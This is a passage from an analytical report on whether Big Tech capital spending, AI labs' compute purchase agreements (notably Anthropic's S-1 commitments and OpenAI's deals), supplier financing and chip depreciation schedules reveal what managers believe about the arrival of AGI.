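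### Could it be a bubble?

Telecoms companies laid far more fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s than customers turned out to need, and AI companies may be making the same mistake. Wachter and Wachter accept that, if so, the productivity gain would be smaller than managers think, or might not exist. But even in a bubble, spending can still be evidence of what managers believe, provided they built too much because of a sincere but mistaken forecast.

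The inference from spending to belief fails if managers are spending on something they don't believe in, perhaps because investors reward them for it. Recent share prices only weakly support that explanation. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% the day after its October results, and Amazon's fell roughly 7% (Chittum 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Both companies had missed analysts' expectations for earnings and revenue, so capital spending was not the only reason. Still, a manager who wanted only to please shareholders would have had reason to promise less spending.

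Spare cash has also become a less plausible explanation for the spending. The combined free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, which is the money left after running the business and paying for capex, fell 70% in a year to $62 billion. Alphabet's capex in the third quarter was 121% of the cash its operations generated. It sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). Companies that have to raise outside money have more to lose from a bad forecast than companies with spare cash.

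Wachter and Wachter take some comfort from the US railways. Railway owners eventually abandoned about 63% of the track that existed at the peak in 1916, but they did so over decades, after income per person had nearly tripled. Data centres are riskier. If chips lose a quarter of their value each year, most of an overbuilt stock will be worth little by the time demand catches up.

### Could it be a race?

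Competition can make firms collectively spend more than any shared belief would justify. Wachter and Wachter cite a 1980 paper by Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz on research races in which the winner takes the whole market. In these races, each firm invests as if it may capture an outsized share, and total investment exceeds what the firms would choose if they cooperated.

For example, suppose five firms each think they have a 40% chance of winning a market worth $1 trillion. Each can justify spending up to $400 billion, so together they could spend $2 trillion. Only one firm can win, so their estimates can't all be right. An observer who treated the total as one sensible investment would conclude that the market was worth at least $2 trillion, twice what each firm thinks it is worth.

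Wachter and Wachter respond by repeating their calculation for each company, assuming that the company expects to be the only survivor. The multiples are 2.0 for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle. So each company's spending implies a large gain in productivity even on its own.

These multiples depend on more than belief in AI, so they don't show which company believes in it most. Oracle's multiple is so high mainly because it spent only $5 billion in 2022, and Amazon's is low partly because its starting figure includes warehouses and delivery. Oracle's customers also pay for some of its equipment in advance or supply their own chips.

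The separate multiples account for firms counting the same market more than once, but not for spending to protect existing profits. Google's search revenue grew 12% in the third quarter, down from 19% in the first, and some investors fear that AI is taking business from Google search. If Alphabet built data centres to defend that business, Wachter and Wachter's formula would count the spending as evidence that Alphabet believes in a productivity gain.

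The formula can also understate companies' beliefs. A firm with a near-monopoly may build less to keep prices high, and cautious managers may pass up investments they expect to be profitable. But with five large companies racing to add capacity, the formula seems more likely to overstate their beliefs.

### Could it be ordinary cloud demand?

Cloud companies have customers waiting. Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% in a year to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, and its operating income tripled to $11.1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew 48%. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply.

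Oracle provides the most direct evidence that existing chips are worth their cost. When contracts for its AI chips expired in the quarter to August 2026, customers renewed them or other customers took over the chips, at prices 20% above the original contracts. Most of those chips were at least four years old. Long Yue's *甲骨文电话会* (2026), a Chinese-language account of Oracle's September earnings call, reports that Oracle was using 97.9% of its AI chips.

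This demand could come close to justifying the spending without AGI. The $250 billion that investors need each year averages $50 billion for each of the five companies, and Google Cloud's operating income already runs at about $44 billion a year. That figure somewhat overstates what Google earns from AI, because Google Cloud also sells ordinary storage and computing, and because Alphabet spreads the cost of its equipment over six years, which makes its yearly costs look lower than spreading it over four would. Oracle is also much further from $50 billion than Google is. Even so, the five companies could reach the required amount by expanding a kind of business that already exists, without machines that can replace most workers.

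Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, makes a similar case. He thinks Amazon's cloud business can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 and reach a trillion dollars in annual revenue within five to ten years. Fitzgerald counted no mentions of "superintelligence" on the October earnings calls of Amazon or Alphabet. Executives talk to investors about revenue, so their silence is poor evidence that they doubt it is coming, but it shows they can defend the spending without appealing to superintelligence.

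Meta relies more on future profits than cloud companies with customers already waiting do. It told investors that Muse, its AI system, takes a lot of computing power to run, and that making it more than ten times as efficient over the next year would make it profitable once revenue reaches scale. Meta's capital spending is therefore better evidence of optimism about future AI than the same sum spent by one of those cloud companies.

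Cloud demand is partly tied to belief in AGI, since AI labs are among the biggest customers. OpenAI and Anthropic have both committed to using gigawatts' worth of Amazon's own AI chips. The labs may be ordering because they expect AGI, but Amazon can supply them without sharing that expectation, as long as it believes they will pay.

### What would a convinced believer spend?

The totals are large, but they may be small compared with what a confident believer in AGI would want to spend. *GATE* (2025), from the research institute Epoch AI, describes a model that offers a benchmark. In the model, investment in chips and research lets AI perform a growing share of the tasks that people do. Automation raises output, and some of the extra output is reinvested in AI. An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest each year to maximise people's consumption over time, giving less weight to future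 consumption.

The planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*. That is about 66 times what the five US companies spent and roughly four fifths of US economic output that year. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that the world could be greatly underinvesting in AI.

Executives may have spent so much less than the model's planner for reasons other than private doubts about AGI. The planner counts benefits to everybody, while a company counts only those it can charge for. In the standard version of the model, the planner also knows exactly how much computing power automation will require. Epoch AI offers an optional version that adds uncertainty, which it expects to produce more moderate investment.

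The model ignores shortages of training data and uses a fixed list of tasks, without distinguishing office work from manual work or allowing new jobs to appear. Epoch AI concedes that the model misses some economic dynamics, but argues that adding bottlenecks until the numbers look reasonable risks building in the desired answer. That is a fair warning about revising the model, but it doesn't make $25 trillion a good guide to what any company could have spent.

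Wachter and Wachter's model gives a similar but less extreme result. Suppose managers had already responded to the first jump and then came to see a 10% chance that AI would become 22 times as productive within a year, as in Wachter and Wachter's reading of Amodei. In the version where firms can get equipment immediately, the amount they want would rise from $1.67 trillion to about $3.65 trillion. If managers were certain of the increase in productivity, it would rise to nearly $37 trillion.

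No company can buy equipment on that scale. Microsoft lowered its 2026 guidance by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, and some component makers now ask for payment in advance. It is therefore unclear whether companies spend less than a believer in advanced AI ideally would because their managers lack that belief or just because they can't get enough chips.

### Large profits or AGI?

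In Wachter and Wachter's model, managers with very different beliefs about AI would want the same amount of equipment, about $1,670 billion. They would want this much if they thought AI had already become 2.7 times as productive and expected no further gain. They would also want it if they saw a gain of only 1.9 times so far but gave even odds to a second gain of the same size next year, or if they thought productivity hadn't improved at all since 2022 but saw a 10% chance of a 33-fold jump within a year.

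The third view is hard to reconcile with Google's cloud profits or Oracle's old chips, so at least some of the gain has probably arrived. The first two views are plausible. Someone could hold the second because they expect AGI, or because they expect next year's models to improve about as much as the last few years' models did.

The totals are strong evidence that managers expect large profits from AI, or at least large losses if they stay out. They are very weak evidence for or against those managers expecting AGI. A cloud company with full data centres would have made much the same purchases either way, and companies that did expect AGI could not have bought much more.

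Spending in 2028 may be more revealing. In the model, firms that expected no further jump would invest only about $420 billion that year, enough to replace old equipment. Firms that saw an even chance of a jump in 2029 would want to invest $1,715 billion. Actual spending near the higher figure would suggest that managers expect AI to keep improving quickly, though they could still be counting on better products for ordinary customers.

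## What do chip and cloud purchase agreements show, and why do labs not buy more?

AI labs rent most of their computing power, or compute, from companies that build data centres, and must order it long before they need it. A lab that expected AGI soon would seem to have strong reason to order as much as it could.

Patel raised this with Amodei in their February 2026 interview. Amodei thought a "country of geniuses" might exist within one to three years, yet two months earlier he had stressed that Anthropic was buying compute more responsibly than its competitors. Patel thought this caution made more sense for someone who expected AGI later. He argued that an AI that could do everything a Nobel Prize winner can would be worth trillions of dollars, so its owner should want the biggest data centre available.

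Amodei replied that his orders were consistent with his forecast. Building or reserving a data centre takes a year or two, so in early 2026 he was deciding how much compute Anthropic would have in 2027. He was fairly sure of the technology but much less sure how soon customers would pay for it. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $10 billion a year. If it kept growing tenfold annually, it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027.

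A lab that trusted this trend could order $1 trillion of compute a year, starting at the end of 2027. Amodei assumed a five-year contract, so the lab would be committing to pay $5 trillion. He said Anthropic would go bankrupt under such a contract even if its revenue reached $800 billion. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, it would be $250 billion by the end of 2027, a quarter of the first year's bill. If the tenfold growth came a year late, revenue would cover a tenth of that bill.

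Nobody could have filled such an order anyway. Amodei estimated that the whole industry was building 10–15 gigawatts of compute in 2026 and would build 30–40 in 2027, with each gigawatt costing $10–15 billion a year. The 2027 capacity would therefore cost at most $600 billion a year. The $10 trillion Patel suggested, even spread over five years, would be more than three times as much a year.

Patel objected that a lab with a country of geniuses would not have to wait for customers. It could have the geniuses start companies or work on better AI. Amodei asked whether $1 trillion of compute a year would achieve much more than $300 billion. Patel thought it would if a competitor had $1 trillion. Amodei agreed there would be some gain, but said the competitor might go bankrupt first.

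Patel's objection is a good one, because geniuses as capable as Amodei describes ought to find profitable work quickly. But they would have to arrive before the lab's bills were due. A lab that badly wants to avoid bankruptcy and is unsure by even a year when they will arrive has good reason to order far less than $1 trillion a year, even if it has no private doubts about AGI.

### How much should a cautious buyer order?

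Economists know this as the newsvendor problem, after the newspaper seller who has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. Suppose $1 of compute earns $2 if customers use it and nothing if it sits idle. A lab that cares only about its average profit keeps adding to its order as long as the next dollar's worth brings in more than it costs:

2 × P(demand exceeds the order) > 1.

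It stops when that probability has fallen to one half, which means that it orders enough for median demand.

Suppose the lab's median forecast is that customers will use $300 billion of compute, with a 10% chance that they will use $100 billion or less. If it orders $300 billion and demand turns out to be $100 billion, it earns $200 billion and cannot pay its bill. To survive this case, a lab with no savings can order at most $200 billion. Each dollar of spare cash lets it order one dollar more, up to the $300 billion it would order if it ignored the risk of bankruptcy.

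A second lab might expect AGI later and put median demand at $200 billion. If it cares only about average profit, it also orders $200 billion. An observer cannot tell from the order whether a lab is cautious with a higher forecast or bolder with a lower one. Anthropic resembles the cautious lab, since Amodei has said it plans around a low-growth case near the 10th percentile.

A lab's compute orders may not reveal a belief in AGI, even if the lab has no fear of ruin. Suppose it sees a 40% chance that AGI will raise demand to $10 trillion and a 60% chance that demand will be $300 billion. Each dollar it spends on compute beyond $300 billion earns $2 if AGI arrives and nothing otherwise. That averages 80 cents, less than the dollar spent, so the lab orders $300 billion, the same amount it would order if it gave AGI no chance.

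Patel would say that compute that runs AI geniuses should earn far more than $2 per dollar. If it earned $10, the extra dollar would bring in $4 on average, and a lab that cared only about average returns would order the full $10 trillion despite a 60% chance of bankruptcy. Amodei's smaller orders therefore suggest that Anthropic places a very high value on survival, which is unsurprising for a company that investors had already valued at $965 billion by mid-2026.

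The example is harsher than reality in one respect, because a lab can use spare compute for research. Amodei told Patel that when demand falls short, a lab makes less money but trains stronger models. When demand is unexpectedly high, the lab makes more money, but serving customers takes compute away from research. On this view, a profitable lab has often ordered too little compute. But research doesn't bring in money to pay this year's bills, so a lab that orders too much could still go bankrupt.

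A lab could also rent out capacity it doesn't need. In 2026 that would have been easy, since Oracle was renting out four-year-old AI chips for more than the original price. But if AGI came late for everyone, several labs might try to get rid of capacity at once.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic disclosed at least $475 billion of promised cloud purchases in its October 2026 S-1. Kahn and Herrera put its total commitments, including leases of computing chips, as high as $750 billion. Anthropic then amended the filing twice, reporting $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases on 2 November (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*) and $900.9 billion on 10 November.

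Anthropic's customers have promised much less. About 80% of its first-half revenue of $16.28 billion came from businesses that pay for what they use, and at the end of June it had only about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract. It has been offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year deals with a minimum spend, which would shift some of the risk to them.

*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes the terms that would apply if Anthropic needed less compute than it ordered. The table combines those terms with the amended minimums for the three big cloud companies, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

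| Supplier | Amount | Period | If Anthropic needs less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | At least $121.3 billion | Through July 2033 | It still pays the minimum |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | Through April 2036 | It still pays the minimum |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Through May 2033 | It still pays the minimum, but can drop capacity that Microsoft never delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | It can leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
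| Google and others, for Google-designed chips | $125–150 billion (an estimate) | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Payment depends on delivery, deployment and price |

The first three are take-or-pay contracts, under which the buyer pays for capacity whether or not it uses it. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference, with some exceptions. Anthropic can end any of the three only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the breach. But Sean notes that Anthropic pays only as the supplier delivers capacity, so a cloud company that finishes a data centre late has to wait for its money.

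In May, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month. The contracts have since grown, and Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything, probably in December 2026. It can't cancel one of the contracts before January 2027 or the other before March. If it gave notice as soon as it could, it would pay at most about $22 billion from December onwards, less than a fifth of the $120.5 billion headline sum. Kahn and Herrera nevertheless count the full sum, which makes up almost a third of their $389.9 billion total for Anthropic's four biggest cloud suppliers.

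Conditions or termination rights apply to $213.8 billion of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in AI commitments, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Anthropic cannot easily get out of the remaining $682 billion or so.

The payment dates are better evidence of Anthropic's expectations than the total. EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion is due in the year after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. The payments up to 2030 average about $106 billion a year, and nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

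Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, calculated that Anthropic earned a little over $2 of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter. To keep that ratio while paying $106 billion a year for compute, Anthropic would need a little over $210 billion of annual revenue, about three times its third-quarter rate. That is ambitious for an ordinary company but modest compared with Amodei's forecast that AI revenue will reach trillions of dollars before 2030. Anthropic could meet these commitments without AGI if its current business kept growing for another year or two.

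If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter rate, the company would take in about $290 billion by the end of 2030. It also had about $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and its November share sale raised another $81.3 billion, according to *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026). The total of about $500 billion would cover the $451.6 billion of compute payments, but the remainder would probably not pay for four years of staff and other costs.

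So a stall would leave Anthropic several years to raise money, renegotiate or find other users for the capacity, and a one-year delay in AGI would be unlikely to ruin it. This fits Amodei's claim that things would have to go "pretty badly" before the company was in financial trouble, although much of its protection comes from the November share sale, which he could not have counted on in February.

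### The price of ordering too little

Anthropic's revenue grew faster in 2026 than Amodei had been willing to plan for. It took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter, compared with $11.6 billion in the second and $1.4 billion a year earlier. The third-quarter figure is equivalent to $68 billion a year. Growing tenfold per year from $10 billion in January would have produced about $42 billion a year by mid-August, the middle of the quarter. In February Amodei had guessed growth would slow somewhat during the year.

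Anthropic had to rent extra compute at short notice. Rijo reports that the company spent $5.0 billion on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year deals. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. The loss also included a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without that charge, the company would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion.

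Anthropic has not published the premium it paid for short-term compute. If the premium was 50%, ordering the same capacity early would have saved about $1.7 billion. The company could easily afford that extra expense, whereas a contract for $1 trillion a year could have destroyed it. This comparison supports Amodei's caution, but it leaves out customers who went elsewhere because Anthropic was short of capacity, which Amodei himself described as the main danger of buying too little.

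Anthropic's orders seem to follow its sales. Its minimum commitment to Google rose by almost $7 billion between the October filing and the amendment a week later. According to Zinner, Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure was roughly double its revenue in early 2025. A year later the bill was 55% of revenue, because sales had grown faster than the capacity it had ordered in advance. A lab that expected rapid growth in ordinary software sales would have behaved much the same way, so the orders are weak evidence of whether Anthropic expects advanced AI soon or much later.

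How a lab uses its compute may be a little more informative. Kahn and Herrera report that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026 on serving customers, and considerably more on computing for research. A company that thought its models had nearly stopped improving would have had little reason to spend so much on research. The spending shows that Anthropic expects further progress, but not how much, because slightly better products each year may be enough to pay for the research.

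### When suppliers lend to their customers

A young company can't easily borrow tens of billions of dollars on its own. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic obtained more than a gigawatt of TPUs, Google's AI chips, without paying for them up front.

Investors led by funds run by the asset manager Apollo agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a company that exists only for this deal. The company buys racks of chips, leases them to Anthropic for five years, and uses the rent to repay the lenders. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so they never risk much more than the value of the equipment already delivered.

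Broadcom, which benefits when more TPUs go into use, guarantees most of the debt. The guarantee protects lenders owed $30 billion, who also have first claim on the company's money. Junior lenders, who provided the other $4.5 billion, have neither benefit. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange to sell the racks. The proceeds go first to the protected lenders, and Broadcom covers any remaining shortfall on their debt, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion.

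Suppose Anthropic defaulted while the company still owed the full $34.5 billion, and the racks sold for $15 billion. The protected lenders would receive all of that, and Broadcom would pay them the other $15 billion they were owed. The junior lenders would lose all $4.5 billion of their money. If AGI came late and Anthropic lost its revenue as a result, most of the loss would therefore fall on Broadcom, a chip company whose managers may have no particular view on AGI.

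The interest rates give a rough idea of how likely the lenders thought a default was. The junior lenders receive 8.5% a year, and most of the protected lenders receive 5.75%. If the junior lenders expected to lose everything in a default, the extra 2.75 percentage points would compensate them for a default risk of about 2.75% a year. If they expected to recover half their money, it would compensate them for a risk of about 5.5%. Lenders usually also want some reward for taking on risk, so the probability they had in mind may be lower.

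Epoch AI concludes that a lack of finance is unlikely to hold back the leading labs soon. Investors provided nearly $50 billion of debt for a programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. But lenders took on Anthropic's credit risk directly for only $4.5 billion, or 13%, of the chip debt. The rest of the chip debt is better evidence of lenders' trust in Broadcom than of their trust in Anthropic.

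The remaining $15.2 billion of that debt pays for five data centres. The cloud company Fluidstack rents them from their developers and supplies the capacity to Anthropic. Google promises to absorb part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying. At one site, Lake Mariner, Google received rights to buy shares in the developer, TeraWulf, in exchange for its guarantee. Google has several reasons to support these projects, including that they put more of its chips into use.

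Broadcom also lends to Anthropic more directly. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an agreement that lets Anthropic pay up to $42 billion of chip rent with notes, which are written promises to pay later. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a period of breach. The interest compounds quarterly, so a note left unpaid for five years would grow by more than half. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) puts Anthropic's total equipment leases with Broadcom at $161.2 billion.

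If AGI arrives late, these notes give Anthropic more time to pay. They also turn Broadcom from a lessor into a creditor that has received no cash for the chips it has supplied. The 9% rate is close to what the unprotected junior lenders charge, which suggests that Broadcom does not regard Anthropic's promise to pay as especially safe.

Money from Google and Amazon would be less help in a downturn. Zinner explains that Anthropic can ask Google for up to $20 billion more through December 2030, but Google can delay payments tied to revenue targets if Anthropic misses those targets. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion in $5 billion installments as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Because both arrangements supply the most money when business is going well, counting them as protection in case AGI arrives late would overestimate how long Anthropic could keep operating.

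Google itself has a lot to lose. Fortune (2026) valued Google's stake of about 14% in Anthropic at roughly $135 billion in June, more than Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google Cloud. If Anthropic failed, Google would lose the value of its shares and much of the future cloud revenue, and might have to pay on its guarantees. It would keep the data centres it owns and could use them for its own models.

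### OpenAI's announcements and orders

OpenAI has announced larger totals than Anthropic, but OpenAI's have been easier to revise. In November 2025, when OpenAI's annualised revenue was heading for $20 billion, Altman wrote that the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026, CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030.

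The two figures cover different periods. Spread evenly, $1.4 trillion over eight years would be $875 billion over five, and OpenAI had probably always meant to spend more in the later years. So the plans may have shrunk by much less than the headlines imply. Still, OpenAI changed its plans just by giving investors a new number, which it could not have done if it had owed the full $1.4 trillion.

Some of these announcements described plans, not final agreements. In September 2025, OpenAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a letter of intent for OpenAI to install at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems and for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as the installation progressed. Two months later, Nvidia warned shareholders in a quarterly filing that it might never sign a final agreement. In February 2026, it invested $30 billion in an OpenAI funding round instead.

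The letter was very weak evidence of what either company believed about AGI, because Nvidia planned to invest in stages and both companies could have stopped if AI progress disappointed them. The $30 billion is better evidence because Nvidia would lose that money if OpenAI failed, although it could expect to get some of it back through chip sales.

AMD, Nvidia's main rival, offered OpenAI a reward for buying its chips. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to install 6 gigawatts of AMD chips, starting with one gigawatt in the second half of 2026. AMD granted it warrants, which are rights to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, at a fixed price of one cent each. OpenAI earns the warrants in stages as it installs the chips and AMD's share price rises. The last stage requires a share price of $600, more than three times the price just before the deal.

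At $600 each, the shares would be worth $96 billion, so the warrants could refund a large part of what OpenAI spends. Because part of OpenAI's return depends on AMD's share price, the order is weaker evidence of what OpenAI believes about AI. If AGI is late and OpenAI stops after the first gigawatt, it gives up the later shares. AMD then loses the sales it had hoped for, but its shareholders keep most of the stake they had offered OpenAI.

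OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with Broadcom covers 10 gigawatts of chips designed by OpenAI, with installation due to finish by the end of 2029. The companies announced that they had signed a term sheet for the racks. A term sheet normally sets out the main points of a later contract. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts in December that he expected little revenue from the project in 2026. Epoch AI notes that Broadcom, Apollo and the investment firm Blackstone also hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts for labs including OpenAI and Anthropic through 2028. That figure is their goal for the business, and no lab has to buy that much.

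Oracle's contract with OpenAI looks much firmer. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the contract was worth more than $300 billion over five years. Oracle's backlog of signed contracts had risen from $138 billion to $455 billion in the three months to August, and press reports attributed most of the increase to OpenAI. Accounting rules allow a company to include only enforceable contracts in that backlog, so Oracle could not have counted a letter of intent.

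Even an enforceable promise is worth only as much as the buyer can pay. The Oracle contract averages $60 billion a year, more than twice OpenAI's annualised revenue, which had just passed $25 billion in February 2026. OpenAI evidently expected to grow quickly, but its owners could also sign knowing that Oracle would bear much of the loss if the growth never came. Oracle has to build the data centres before OpenAI pays to use them, and it would still have the buildings and the debts if OpenAI couldn't pay.

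A similar contract from Microsoft or Google would be stronger evidence of confidence, because those companies could honour it with the large profits from their other businesses. A very large order from a lab that depends on continued fundraising can reflect either great confidence or a willingness to let suppliers take the loss.

### Who gets the chips if AGI comes early?

Some contract terms, such as the right to cancel, should matter much more to a lab that expects AGI soon than to one that expects ordinary growth. SpaceX can end its contracts with Anthropic on the same 90 days' notice, and it could use the chips itself. Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's S-1, in which the company reported training its Grok 5 model at one of the two sites where Anthropic rents capacity.

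If AGI looked close in late 2027, SpaceX could take the chips back just when Anthropic most wanted them. A lab sure of AGI by 2028 would pay a good deal to remove that right, while one worried about having too much capacity would be glad to have the same right itself. Anthropic's acceptance of these terms is weak evidence that it was worried about excess capacity, but it was short of compute in 2026 and may not have been able to get better terms.

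The big cloud companies pose a milder version of the same problem. Anthropic warned in its S-1 that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which build competing models, could put their own computing needs first. According to Forlini, Anthropic has started a programme, Anthropic Direct, to reduce its dependence on the cloud companies. Partners will find the land and power and run the data centres, and Anthropic will lease the compute from these partners for $125.2 billion, excluding interest, over five years.

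Control over its own computing capacity would be especially valuable to a lab that expected a decisive year or two. But Anthropic also expects the programme to save money in the long term, and those savings alone would justify it for a company that did not expect AGI.

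## How far ahead do leases, loans and equipment lifetimes look?

Some commitments made by the companies that supply AI labs last much longer than the labs' own contracts. In February 2026, Alphabet sold a bond due in 2126. A month earlier, Hassabis, who runs its AI lab, had estimated a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade. An observer might take the bond as evidence that Alphabet's finance department doesn't believe his forecast.

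But the same companies also make commitments of only four or five years. *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) lists the useful lives of servers given in annual reports. A server's useful life is the number of years over which a company spreads its cost in its accounts. The table compares these useful lives with some longer commitments. CoreWeave is a smaller cloud company that specialises in renting out AI chips.

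| Commitment | Length | Recent change and stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's servers | Six years, or five for some | From five to six in 2024; back to five for some in 2025, because of the pace of AI development |
| Meta's servers | Five to 5.5 years | Most to 5.5 in 2025, after a review |
| Alphabet's servers | Generally six years | None in its 2025 accounts |
| Microsoft's servers | Two to six years | None in its accounts to June 2026 |
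| CoreWeave's equipment | Six years | From five to six in 2023 |
| Microsoft's data-centre leases not yet begun | One to 20 years | Total more than tripled in the year to June 2026 |
| Meta's data-centre leases not yet begun | Over one year to 30 years | Total rose by about half in the second quarter of 2026 |
| Meta's lease at its Hyperion campus | Four years, with options to extend | Signed in October 2025 |
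| Microsoft's contract for nuclear power | 20 years | Signed in September 2024 |
| Alphabet's longest bond | 100 years | Sold in February 2026 |

### How a longer life raises profit

Suppose a company pays $100 billion upfront for chips. It records the cost gradually, as depreciation, at $25 billion a year over four years or $16.7 billion a year over six. Choosing six years instead of four raises reported profit before tax by $8.3 billion in each of the first four years. It lowers profit by $16.7 billion in each of the last two, when the four-year schedule would have no cost left to record.

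A company that overestimates how long its equipment will last has to record higher costs later. If it spreads the cost of $100 billion of chips evenly over six years, but finds after three that they will last only five, it has two years left to record the remaining $50 billion. The yearly cost rises from about $17 billion to $25 billion. US accounting rules don't require the company to correct the profits it has already reported.

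On 1 January 2025, Amazon shortened its estimate of how long some of its equipment would last, while Meta lengthened its own estimate. According to Sean, Amazon's change added $1.4 billion to its depreciation that year, and Meta's cut its depreciation by $2.92 billion. Both companies were spending heavily on AI and watching the same technology improve, so the difference is unlikely to come from different expectations about when advanced AI will arrive.

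Companies can also change an asset's estimated lifetime for accounting reasons. In July 2026, Microsoft raised the life of its data-centre buildings from 15 to 25 years. Under US rules, a lease that covers most of a building's remaining life usually counts as a finance lease, which Microsoft includes in its capital spending. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year one, so it may now count as an operating lease, which Microsoft excludes from capital spending. Hood told CFO Dive that the change would have only "a minimal benefit" for operating income and a greater effect on capital spending. Fortune (2026) reported that the change lowered Microsoft's 2026 spending forecast from $190 billion to $175 billion, although the company still planned to spend the same amount.

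### Do AI chips really last six years?

Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 crash, thinks the big technology companies assume equipment lifetimes that are far too long. *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026) quotes him calling the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". Burry estimates that the companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, or about $59 billion a year.

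Burry's estimate is plausible if chips last only three years. Cutting the life of $100 billion of chips from six years to three adds $16.7 billion a year to depreciation, so about $350 billion of chips would produce the gap he estimates. The five biggest US spenders put more than that into capital spending in 2025 alone, though only part of it went on chips.

But chips seem to run for much longer than three years. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, notes that cloud companies withdrew earlier generations of AI chips seven to nine years after launch, while they still worked. Counting from launch somewhat overstates how long individual chips served, since cloud companies may have bought many of them years later. At one research cluster with about 1,050 newer chips, operators replaced fewer than 1% a year.

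The companies reply that old chips still earn money. In November 2026, Nadella said that better software can keep old hardware productive for longer. Oracle's old chips now rent for more than they first did, which supports that reply.

Cooper doesn't think the companies' estimates are unreasonable. A useful life is how long a particular company expects to use its equipment, so two companies can reasonably choose different lives for the same chip. Annual depreciation also depends on the expected resale price. A company that buys $100 billion of chips and expects to sell them after three years for $50 billion records $16.7 billion of depreciation a year, the same as one that expects to keep them for six years and then throw them away. Managers who choose too long a life eventually have to explain a loss, as Amazon did when it recorded about $920 million of charges on equipment it retired early.

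*How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) argues that the fact that chips still work doesn't prove that the accounting is right or that the investment was good. Zeoli adds that chips earn most of their money early. Suppose a $40,000 chip earns $20,000 after running costs in its first year, then $12,000, $6,000, $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000 over the next five years. It brings in $44,000 in total, more than it cost, but an investor who wants a return of 15% a year should pay no more than about $33,600 for it. Spreading the cost evenly over the six years also makes the chip look very profitable in the first year, with a recorded profit of $13,300, and like a burden in the sixth, with a recorded loss of $5,700.

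So Burry is probably wrong about how long chips run, but he may be right that the companies' current profits are overstated. Neither conclusion depends on when AGI arrives.

### Faster progress can shorten or lengthen a chip's life

Amazon said it shortened the useful life of some equipment because of rapid AI progress. But the same progress could keep old chips in use for longer.

Suppose an old chip costs 50 cents an hour to run and does one unit of work an hour, which customers buy for $2. If new chips that did four times as much work for the same cost were plentiful, they could push the price of a unit down to 50 cents. The old chip would then earn nothing after running costs, and its owner might as well switch it off. But if better AI made each unit of work worth $4 and factories couldn't make enough new chips, the old chip would earn $3.50 an hour after running costs.

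How long a chip stays in use also depends on whether chips or electricity are scarcer. An operator with spare power has reason to keep any chip that covers its running costs, but one without spare power may replace a profitable old chip with a new one that does four times the work with the same electricity.

Oracle's higher prices suggest that in 2026 the shortage of computing power mattered more than the arrival of better chips, though that could change quickly once supply catches up. A company might therefore assume a six-year life for its chips because it expects slow progress, or because it expects AGI to make every available chip valuable.

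### Meta's four-year lease in Louisiana

Hyperion is a data-centre campus that Meta is developing in Richland Parish, Louisiana. Meta (2025) announced that funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital would own 80% of the campus through a joint venture, and Meta the other 20%. The two sides agreed to fund about $27 billion of development costs in the same proportions. This covers the buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network equipment, but not the chips.

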